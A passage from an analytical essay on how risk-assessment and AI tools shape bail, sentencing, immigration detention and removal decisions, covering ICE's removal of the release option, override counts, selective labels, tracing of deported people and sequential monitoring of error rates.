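Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated the effect of having the county follow the tool automatically. Following it would have led to needless bail more often, with no clear difference in missed misconduct. For missed court dates, the judge was better if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed case. For violent crime, the judge was better unless a missed crime was more than about three times as bad as needless bail. At the other ratios they tested, they couldn't determine which was better, and they found no ratio at which the tool was better. A county that considered a missed violent crime ten times as bad as needless bail couldn't tell from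 this trial whether to prefer the judge or the tool.

Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also recommended more needless bail than the judge imposed. Its prompt included an instruction to impose bail if the risks were "too high" but gave no threshold. The result may therefore reflect the model's default cost ratio as much as its ability to judge risk.

The researchers found few cases in which the judge should see the tool's recommendation, and most involved people with high scores for all three risks. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point. The interim data cover about 40 percent of the trial's cases and come from one county, so the final results could differ.

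### Risk scores in sentencing

Judges in Virginia were explicitly told that risk scores should help reduce the prison population, according to a lecture abstract (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). They gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

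An earlier version of the study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time and were lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. The leniency may not be a mistake, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. But age is one of the most important inputs to the score, so a judge who sets it aside loses much of the benefit the tool's designers expected. The state needed to decide how much weight to give youth before it introduced the scores.

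*State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, limits how a sentencing judge may use a score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. The judge may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must include warnings for the judge, among them that the company keeps its method secret and that studies have raised questions about whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

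These rules don't tell a judge how far to discount a score. A judge could also write down independent reasons after the score has influenced the sentence. To learn whether the warnings work, a court would have to compare sentences imposed with and without them.

### How ICE removed the option to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain people while their removal cases continue. In 2013, its officers began using the Risk Classification Assessment, which weighs factors such as criminal history and flight risk. According to The Intercept (2020), the tool could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, or referral to a supervisor. Data obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union show that ICE removed the bond option in 2015. On 5 June 2017, it also removed the release option.

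The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, said it had removed the release recommendation to align the process with a presidential order on immigration enforcement. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* also quotes an ICE spokesperson as saying that the tool could still make recommendations about bond and that deportation officers always made the final decision. The statement about bond conflicts with the data from New York.

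Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, examined how officers used their authority to override the tool's recommendations. When ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, it also made the tool refer two thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so the tool began recommending detention in more than 90 percent of cases. Hausman compared decisions just before and after the change and found that it cut the share of people released, with or without bond, from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people.

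Automation bias may explain this, but ICE officers answer to their supervisors and may have taken the new recommendations as an instruction. Either way, the officers' final say did little to protect people from a change in the software.

In New York, ICE used to hold without bond 53 percent of the people whom the tool rated as a low flight risk and a low danger. After it changed the tool's recommendation for them, it held 96 percent. ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It said that officers considered each case individually, that most of the people it arrested had convictions or pending charges, and that more people were failing to attend hearings. Judge Hellerstein nevertheless granted an injunction against the practice in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020). The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?* quotes the judge as saying that whether the tool,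 the officers or a supervisor had caused the increase "really does not make a difference". A test of the tool's risk ratings alone would have missed the problem, because ICE had changed the recommendation that went with them.

Later audit figures are harder to interpret. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports an inspector general's finding from 2024 that ICE released only 3 percent of the people the tool said to detain. AILA (2026), an article in the American Immigration Lawyers Association's law journal, treats this as evidence of blind reliance on the tool. But officers might have detained the same people without it, so Hausman's before-and-after comparison is better evidence of the tool's influence.

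The inspector general was mainly concerned that ICE had released high-risk people, and recommended that officers document their reasons, especially when they don't follow the tool's advice. If a tool never recommends release, this rule puts most of the paperwork on officers who want to release someone.

### Extra work for one choice

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has a similar imbalance. The department told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that the tool uses rules to recommend which immigration action to consider next, so that staff spend less time searching for cases. Some of its recommendations concern returning people to their home countries. An official who rejects one of these has to write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons, while an official who accepts it clicks a button and confirms that other records are up to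 date, according to Asian Lite (2024).

The campaign group Privacy International, which obtained the training materials, argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting IPIC's suggestions. The Home Office declined to comment on whether it does. The group's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) asks the regulator to act. IPIC suggests the next step in a case and doesn't determine whether someone would be safe in their home country. The manuals don't show how often officials accept its suggestions.

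Even a little extra work could matter if an official is undecided. If wrongly returning someone is 10 times as bad as wrongly letting someone stay, an official should return only people whose risk of persecution is below about 9 percent. If the official also counts the paperwork for rejecting a return as half as bad as wrongly letting someone stay, that limit rises to 1.5/11, or about 14 percent. This has the same effect as treating a wrongful return as only about 6 times as bad.

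The Home Office decided to use AI across asylum processing despite the 9 percent error rate in its pilot of AI summaries. It said this could save up to an hour per case "without compromising on the quality of human decisions", according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The error rate doesn't show how many mistakes caseworkers caught. To notice that a summary leaves something out, a caseworker has to read the interview transcript, which is the work the summary is supposed to save. The department could have caseworkers decide the same set of past cases with and without summaries and compare the results.

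### Human review as an exemption

DHS often argues that its tools fall outside the federal rules on "high-impact" AI because they only support human decisions and aren't a principal basis for them. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active high-impact uses in the department's January inventory. DHS had decided that another 46 uses were not high-impact, although federal policy presumes they are. According to Just Security, DHS had used similar reasoning under the previous administration's rules.

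One of the 46 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants for ICE's removal officers. DHS says the tool's output is limited to address data and isn't a principal basis for any decision with a significant effect. Although an address can't establish whether ICE may legally remove someone, it may determine whose home officers visit, and a wrong address could send them to the wrong family.

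In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects to the department's reasoning in general, arguing that people can't review an AI's output without being influenced by it. One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. Agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Human review is especially weak here because agents never see what the system ignored. The influence varies, though. In Dane County, the judge still disagreed with about a quarter of the recommendations after seeing them. DHS could measure how much each tool changes its officers' decisions instead of assuming that a human reviewer makes the tool unimportant.

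The classification also affects what the public can find out. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection removed a traveller identity tool from the high-impact category in July. The agency gave no reason and deleted the risk-management information it had already published, but DHS moved one airport screening tool into the category. ICE retired its Hurricane Score, a high-impact tool that rated how likely people under supervision were to abscond. Lawfare explains that closer monitoring made someone more likely to get a high score, which could justify closer monitoring still. An officer who routinely accepted the score would have kept this cycle going.

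### Why accurate advice can lead to worse decisions

People may check less once they have advice, even if they are perfectly rational. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show this with a doctor who can pay for tests before deciding whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 30 percent | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60 percent | −3 |
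| Severe illness | 10 percent | 3 |

Leaving a patient untreated has a value of 0. Without AI, the doctor's decisions after testing are worth an average of 0.364 per patient, and the effort of testing subtracts 0.244. Suppose an AI then identifies every severe case with certainty. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per patient. Treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them, including those with a mild illness whom treatment would have helped. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6 percent, although the AI is never wrong. The doctor is still better off overall because testing no longer takes any effort.

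Their other example is closer to triage. Correctly classifying a case is worth 30 points in each of three serious categories and 5 points in a routine category. Without advice, staff concentrate on telling the serious categories apart. If an AI indicates that a patient is probably routine, they start to use the routine category and look less closely for the serious ones. Average checking effort falls by nearly half. Decision quality falls by only 0.6 percent, but it is people with serious conditions who lose out.

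Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible conditions, such as emergency and no emergency. They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own values, so the proof doesn't rule out harm to patients if a nurse gives too little weight to missed emergencies. They also assume that people know exactly how reliable the advice is. Their model shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. The researchers recommend that audits record follow-up tests and file reviews as well as final decisions.

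Agencies may also want a tool that undercounts some harms. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that agencies act on the public's behalf but may put their own interests first, and that secrecy can hide this. Suppose a wrongful detention does 10 units of harm, but the agency bears only 1, the cost of a bed. Failing to detain someone who absconds does 5 units of harm, all of which the agency bears as blame. If the agency counts all the harm, it should detain someone only if the probability of absconding is above 10/15, or 67 percent. If it counts only the harm it bears, it would detain anyone above 1/6, or about 17 percent.

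Cofone and Strandburg propose that a strong imbalance between the two kinds of error should create a presumption that the agency must disclose more about its system, unless it can justify the imbalance. A presumption is about right, because lopsided errors aren't proof of self-interest. In the running example, even the best policy makes about 25 needless referrals for every missed emergency. A hospital could answer the presumption by publishing its cost ratio and showing that the imbalance follows from that ratio. ICE could reply that it was carrying out an elected president's policy. But ICE changed its tool in 2017 and the public learned of it only in 2018, so nobody outside the agency could challenge the policy when it took effect.

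### Three checks on the whole process

An agency should first compare decisions made with and without the advice. The most reliable way is to assign the advice at random, as in Dane County. If withholding advice from live cases would be unacceptable, officials can record a provisional decision before they see the advice and a final one afterwards, or decide closed cases again. The agency can then estimate the cost ratio of the whole process by applying the test for language models to the officials' final decisions. If nurses refer half of the patients whose risk the advisor puts at 20 percent, and a smaller share of those at lower risk, the hospital is acting on a ratio of about 4 to 1, even if the advisor uses 10 to 1. Nurses will be right to depart from the advice in some cases because they can see the patient, so the hospital should follow up the cases where they did so before it blames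 them.

The agency should also count overrides in each direction. The figures for Virginia and ICE come from Hausman:

| Decision | Overrides of the harsher recommendation | Overrides of the milder recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Dane County | 48 percent | 11 percent |
| Sentencing in Virginia | 27 percent | 57 percent |
| ICE detention before June 2017 | Almost none | Well over half |

The Dane County judge mostly made the outcome milder than the tool advised, while Virginia's judges and ICE's officers tended to make it harsher. A single override rate would hide this difference. The agency also has to count how often the tool makes each recommendation, because after June 2017 ICE's officers had no release recommendations to override. It should record every change to the list of possible recommendations, with the reason and the date.

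The last check is to time how long staff take to accept and to reject each kind of recommendation, including writing any reasons and getting any supervisor's approval. If one error is much worse than the other, the choice that risks it should take more work. An official should have to explain why a person would be safe before accepting a recommendation to return them, but should be able to reject it with one click. In triage, a nurse should have to give a reason for sending home a patient whom the advisor would refer. Written reasons can become boilerplate, so the agency should also record how often staff order tests or open the full transcript. If they do so less often in serious cases after the advisor is introduced, the agency should investigate even if its override figures look normal.

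## Monitoring a system whose worst errors are rarely observed

An agency can count overrides from its own files, but those files often don't show whether a decision was right. If a court releases a defendant who then commits another crime, the police may record an arrest, but nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls such data selectively labelled, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

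The gap in observed outcomes differs from one decision to another. Cash bail hides only some outcomes because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, defendants who pay it go free and may still miss court or commit a crime. A patient sent home by one hospital may die at home or go to another hospital, and the first hospital may not find out. When an immigration agency removes someone, the outcome occurs in another country, where the agency rarely checks.

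### How retraining can make the hidden error more common

Retraining a risk model doesn't correct errors that lead to detention, because the court can't observe whether detained defendants would have reoffended if released. Suppose two groups of defendants both have a 20 percent risk of reoffending, and a court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30 percent. By chance, the first model estimates the risk at 10 percent for one group and 40 percent for the other. The court releases the first group and sees how many reoffend, so the next model corrects that estimate to 20 percent. The court detains the second group and can't see how many would have reoffended, so that estimate stays at 40 percent.

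Removal records can mislead a model even more. Suppose an agency has returned 300 people to one region and hears that three came to harm. If it records the other 297 as safe and retrains its advisor on those records, the estimated risk for that region is 1 percent. Even if the advisor counts a wrongful removal as ten times as bad as wrongly letting someone stay, it will recommend removing everyone who comes from there. Each new removal then adds another apparently safe return to the data, unless the agency hears of harm.

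*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far as possible from the right one, even if the population never changes. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender accepts only one in ten. A very simple model trained on all the outcomes would give everyone a 50 percent chance of repaying. After retraining on the accepted tenth, the same model predicts default for the other nine tenths with as much confidence as its settings allow.

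One remedy is to assume a range for the probability of each unseen outcome and train the model against the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. But an agency that knows nothing about what happened to the people it returned would have to use a range of 0 to 100 percent, which gives the model little to learn from.

Performance figures based only on observed outcomes may not reveal a model's worst errors. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates a lender that tightens its approval threshold once, after which every later model rejects everyone in one group. On the outcomes the lender could see, the model's AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.774 without the change, so a lender watching only its own records would have thought the stricter threshold had helped. On an unbiased sample,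 the AUROC was 0.638, compared with 0.756 without the change.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Suppose the agency learned of the three people who came to harm because it had traced 60 of the 300. The rate among those it traced is 3/60, or 5 percent. If all 240 of the others are safe, the true rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. If all of them came to harm, it is 243/300, or 81 percent. The records alone can't narrow this range, but an assumption about the people the agency didn't trace can:

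| Harm among the 240 untraced people | Rate among all 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 percent |
| Same rate as those traced | 5 percent |
| Three times the rate of those traced | 13 percent |
| Everyone | 81 percent |

If the untraced people came to harm at more than 2.25 times the rate of the traced people, the overall rate is above 10 percent. An official who wants to rely on the 5 percent figure should therefore have a reason to think the ratio is lower than that.

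*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get a single figure under selective labels. People with known outcomes must be no safer than others whose files look alike, and every kind of case must have some chance of a known outcome. The first assumption fails if people in prison or in hiding are harder to trace, and the second fails if the agency never traces anyone in a war zone. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a range for a model's error rates when a judge may have acted on something the file doesn't mention.

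### What follow-up of deported people has found

Governments have left most of this work to others. *Post-deportation risks for failed asylum seekers* (Alpes, Blondel and colleagues, 2017) says that little is known about what happens to people after deportation and calls for independent monitoring.

Human Rights Watch's *US: Deported Salvadorans Abused, Killed* (2020) identified 138 people killed in El Salvador since 2013 after deportation from the United States. More than 70 others had suffered beatings, sexual assault, extortion or torture. The Conversation called it the first systematic effort to learn what happened to deported Salvadorans. The research took a year and a half and drew on interviews with close to 150 people, press reports and court files. According to the East Boston Times-Free Press, the researchers found no official tally and thought the true number of deaths was probably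 higher.

These figures establish a minimum number of deaths, but not a rate, because Human Rights Watch didn't compare them with the total number of people deported. Its researchers were also looking for cases of harm, so the people they found aren't a fair sample. Not every death resulted from a wrongly refused asylum claim, since some people faced deportation because of criminal convictions. But according to AP, most of the deaths came within a year of return and some within days, so an agency that waited a year to make contact would be too late to help many of the people in danger.

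During a year-long investigation of deportations to Cameroon, a Human Rights Watch (2022) researcher spoke to 41 asylum seekers whom the United States had deported between 2019 and 2021. An immigration judge had dismissed one man's earlier experience as a "brief, isolated one-time incident". Three months after his deportation, soldiers beat him severely at his home. Mother Jones' *Trump Sent Asylum Seekers Back Into “the Depths of Hell”* reports that government forces had detained as many as 39 of those who returned, and that the investigation found 13 instances of torture or physical or sexual abuse.

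Follow-up is now harder because the United States also deports people to countries that aren't their own. In early 2026 it sent 17 people from nine other African countries to Cameroon. Human Rights Watch's *Abuses in Cameroon After US Deports Third-Country Nationals* (2026) reports that authorities there detained and abused journalists who tried to interview such deportees. Reuters' *Ghana took in Trump's deported West Africans. Then it forced them home* (2026) describes Rabbiatu Kuyateh, who was deported to Ghana and said she was then flown against her will to Sierra Leone, where she feared torture. An agency that recorded only her arrival in Ghana would have missed the second flight.

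### Estimating the missing errors

The most direct remedy is to trace a random sample. If the agency picks 60 of the 300 people at random before they leave, and puts all its effort into finding them, it might reach 48 and learn that two came to harm. The rate in the sample is then between 2/60 and 14/60, or 3 to 23 percent. Sampling error widens that range a little, but the range is still far narrower than 1 to 81 percent. The method assumes that people will talk honestly and that contact doesn't endanger them, so an independent organisation should do the tracing. The agency would need to trace 59 people and find none harmed to support a 5 percent limit, by the earlier arithmetic for caps.

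For detention, Chien and colleagues suggest approving a random sample of the people the model would reject, though they warn that this can harm the people chosen. A court could reasonably release a random share of defendants just above its threshold, where the decision is close anyway, but an immigration agency can't remove people at random to see what happens to them.

Courts can also use differences in leniency between judges to evaluate a model. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 reoffend. The court has the model rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and sets aside the ten riskiest. If seven of those ten reoffended, then 11 of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than the strict judge's 14 at the same release rate.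 The comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. It estimated that following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8 percent without more jailing, or cut the jail population by 42 percent without more crime. These estimates come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides. In the Dane County trial, where a judge decided after seeing a tool's advice, the advice had no clear effect on errors.

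Comparing lenient and strict officials helps measure the harm from removals only if someone traces the people returned. Suppose two officials receive similar claims. For every 100 claims, the stricter official returns 20 more people, and four more returned people are harmed. If the stricter official returns everyone the other would, the extra removals carry a 20 percent risk of harm, twice the one-in-ten level.

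Successful appeals are a cheaper substitute for outcomes, but many people never appeal, and a court may overturn a refusal because of a procedural mistake. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives a way to correct a cheap measure like this one with a smaller number of careful audits:

error rate = reversal rate in all cases + (audited error rate − reversal rate in the audited cases)

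Suppose courts reverse 6 percent of an agency's 2,000 refusals. An expert panel re-examines a random sample of 200 and finds that 9 percent were wrong, though courts had reversed only 4 percent of those 200. The estimated error rate for all 2,000 is then 6 + (9 − 4), or 11 percent. But the panel also works from the file, so it can't correct a mistake that every reader of the file would make.

The same weakness limits blind second review, in which another official decides the case without seeing the first decision. If two officials disagree in 12 of 100 cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 6 percent. It could be higher, because they may both be wrong in cases where they agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using agreement between experts to fill in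 missing outcomes, which is sound only if the agreement comes from expertise. Two officials who rely on the same outdated country guidance can agree and both be wrong. For removals, an agency should use second review to find doubtful cases before anyone leaves, and tracing to estimate how many people come to harm.

### Repeated checks on a running system

Tests before deployment can't reveal later changes, so an agency has to keep checking the system. If it runs a standard test with a 5 percent false alarm rate on new data every month, it has a 71 percent chance of at least one false alarm in two years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals require a sample size fixed in advance, so they don't hold when an observer looks repeatedly and stops when something seems wrong.

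A sequential test solves this with a running score that starts at 1. Suppose a hospital wants an alarm if its advisor misses more than 5 percent of emergencies, and is especially worried about a rate of 10 percent. Each time it confirms an emergency, it multiplies the score by how likely the result would be at 10 percent, divided by how likely it would be at 5 percent:

- a missed emergency: 0.10/0.05 = 2
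- a caught emergency: 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the true miss rate is 5 percent or less, Ville's inequality limits the chance of the alarm ever sounding to 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks the score. After 100 emergencies, 11 misses give a score of about 17 and 12 misses give about 35. If the true miss rate is 10 percent, the alarm sounds after about 150 emergencies on average. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses the same principle to calculate a range for the share of true cases a model finds, and that range stays valid at every check.

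The hospital should test separately for missed emergencies and needless referrals in each group of patients. Two error rates and five groups make ten tests, and raising the alarm level from 20 to 200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent. However, the higher level means that a real problem in a small group takes longer to detect.

An alarm doesn't show what has gone wrong. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates two causes of an alarm in a model that predicts which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. If interest rates fall, more people repay at every level of predicted risk, and the lender only needs to recalibrate the probabilities. If the scores no longer distinguish the people who repay early from those who don't, the lender needs to review the model. Xu isolates the second problem by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and testing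 only which loans were repaid early.

On American mortgage data from 2016 to 2025, Xu's test for the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, but the main test of the scores never did. A more sensitive rule, which allows more false alarms, detected a decline in April 2018 in a model that nobody had updated. Xu also found that most of the monthly variation in AUROC would have occurred even if the link between scores and repayments had stayed the same, so one bad month isn't enough reason for a hospital to replace its advisor.

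All these tests require known outcomes. Lenders learn of every early repayment, but an asylum agency would have to rely on traced cases. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists methods that use late outcomes, outcomes the agency pays to collect, or a second model that predicts where the first is wrong. The second model would be a poor choice for removals because it would have to be trained on the same records that omit the harm.

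The hospital should also recheck its threshold when the mix of cases shifts. A threshold of 1/11 that comes directly from the ratio of harms can stay if the developer recalibrates the probabilities. But the hospital has to reset a threshold it chose by adding up errors on local cases, because that threshold depends on the old mix.

The agency's record of changes to the list of possible recommendations should also cover every weight and threshold, and name the person who approved each change. After each change, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same set of past cases and record how many recommendations differ. Such a log would have made it immediately obvious that ICE had removed the release option from its detention tool.

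### What outsiders can verify

American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the Department of Homeland Security and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Congress's audit office found in February that the inventory contained the required information. That office reviewed what the department had filed, not whether the tools were accurate.

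The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app ICE uses to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, shows that a form can be complete and still contain little information. EconoTimes quotes its answer on monitoring for harm to civil rights: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results or error rate. According to the entry, ICE doesn't test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to another agency.

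Outsiders can learn more by comparing versions of the inventory. In the January version, more than 80 percent of the risk-management fields appeared to be empty, according to Tech Policy Press. By July the department had filled in most of these fields for high-impact tools. But FedScoop found that ICE had moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The July version also showed that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year before the inventory listed that use.

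A comparison can't reveal a tool that the department left out. EconoTimes reports that an earlier inspector general's audit found 66 AI uses on the department's internal list that it had excluded from the public one without formal justification. Officials can also waive the rules. Froude notes that federal policy already lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the safeguards for high-impact tools, and Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a new department directive extends waivers to any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses.

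An outsider can therefore check that a listed tool exists, when the department says it started using it, how the department classifies it and whether the entry has changed. The inventory doesn't show which cost ratio the tool applies or how often it is wrong. For a tool used in removals, outsiders would learn much more if the agency also published how many people it returned, how many of them it traced and how many of those it traced came to harm. If those figures were 300, 60 and 3, the rate of harm would lie somewhere between 1 and 81 percent, because the outcomes of the other 240 people would be unknown, and readers could ask the agency why it hadn't traced more of them.
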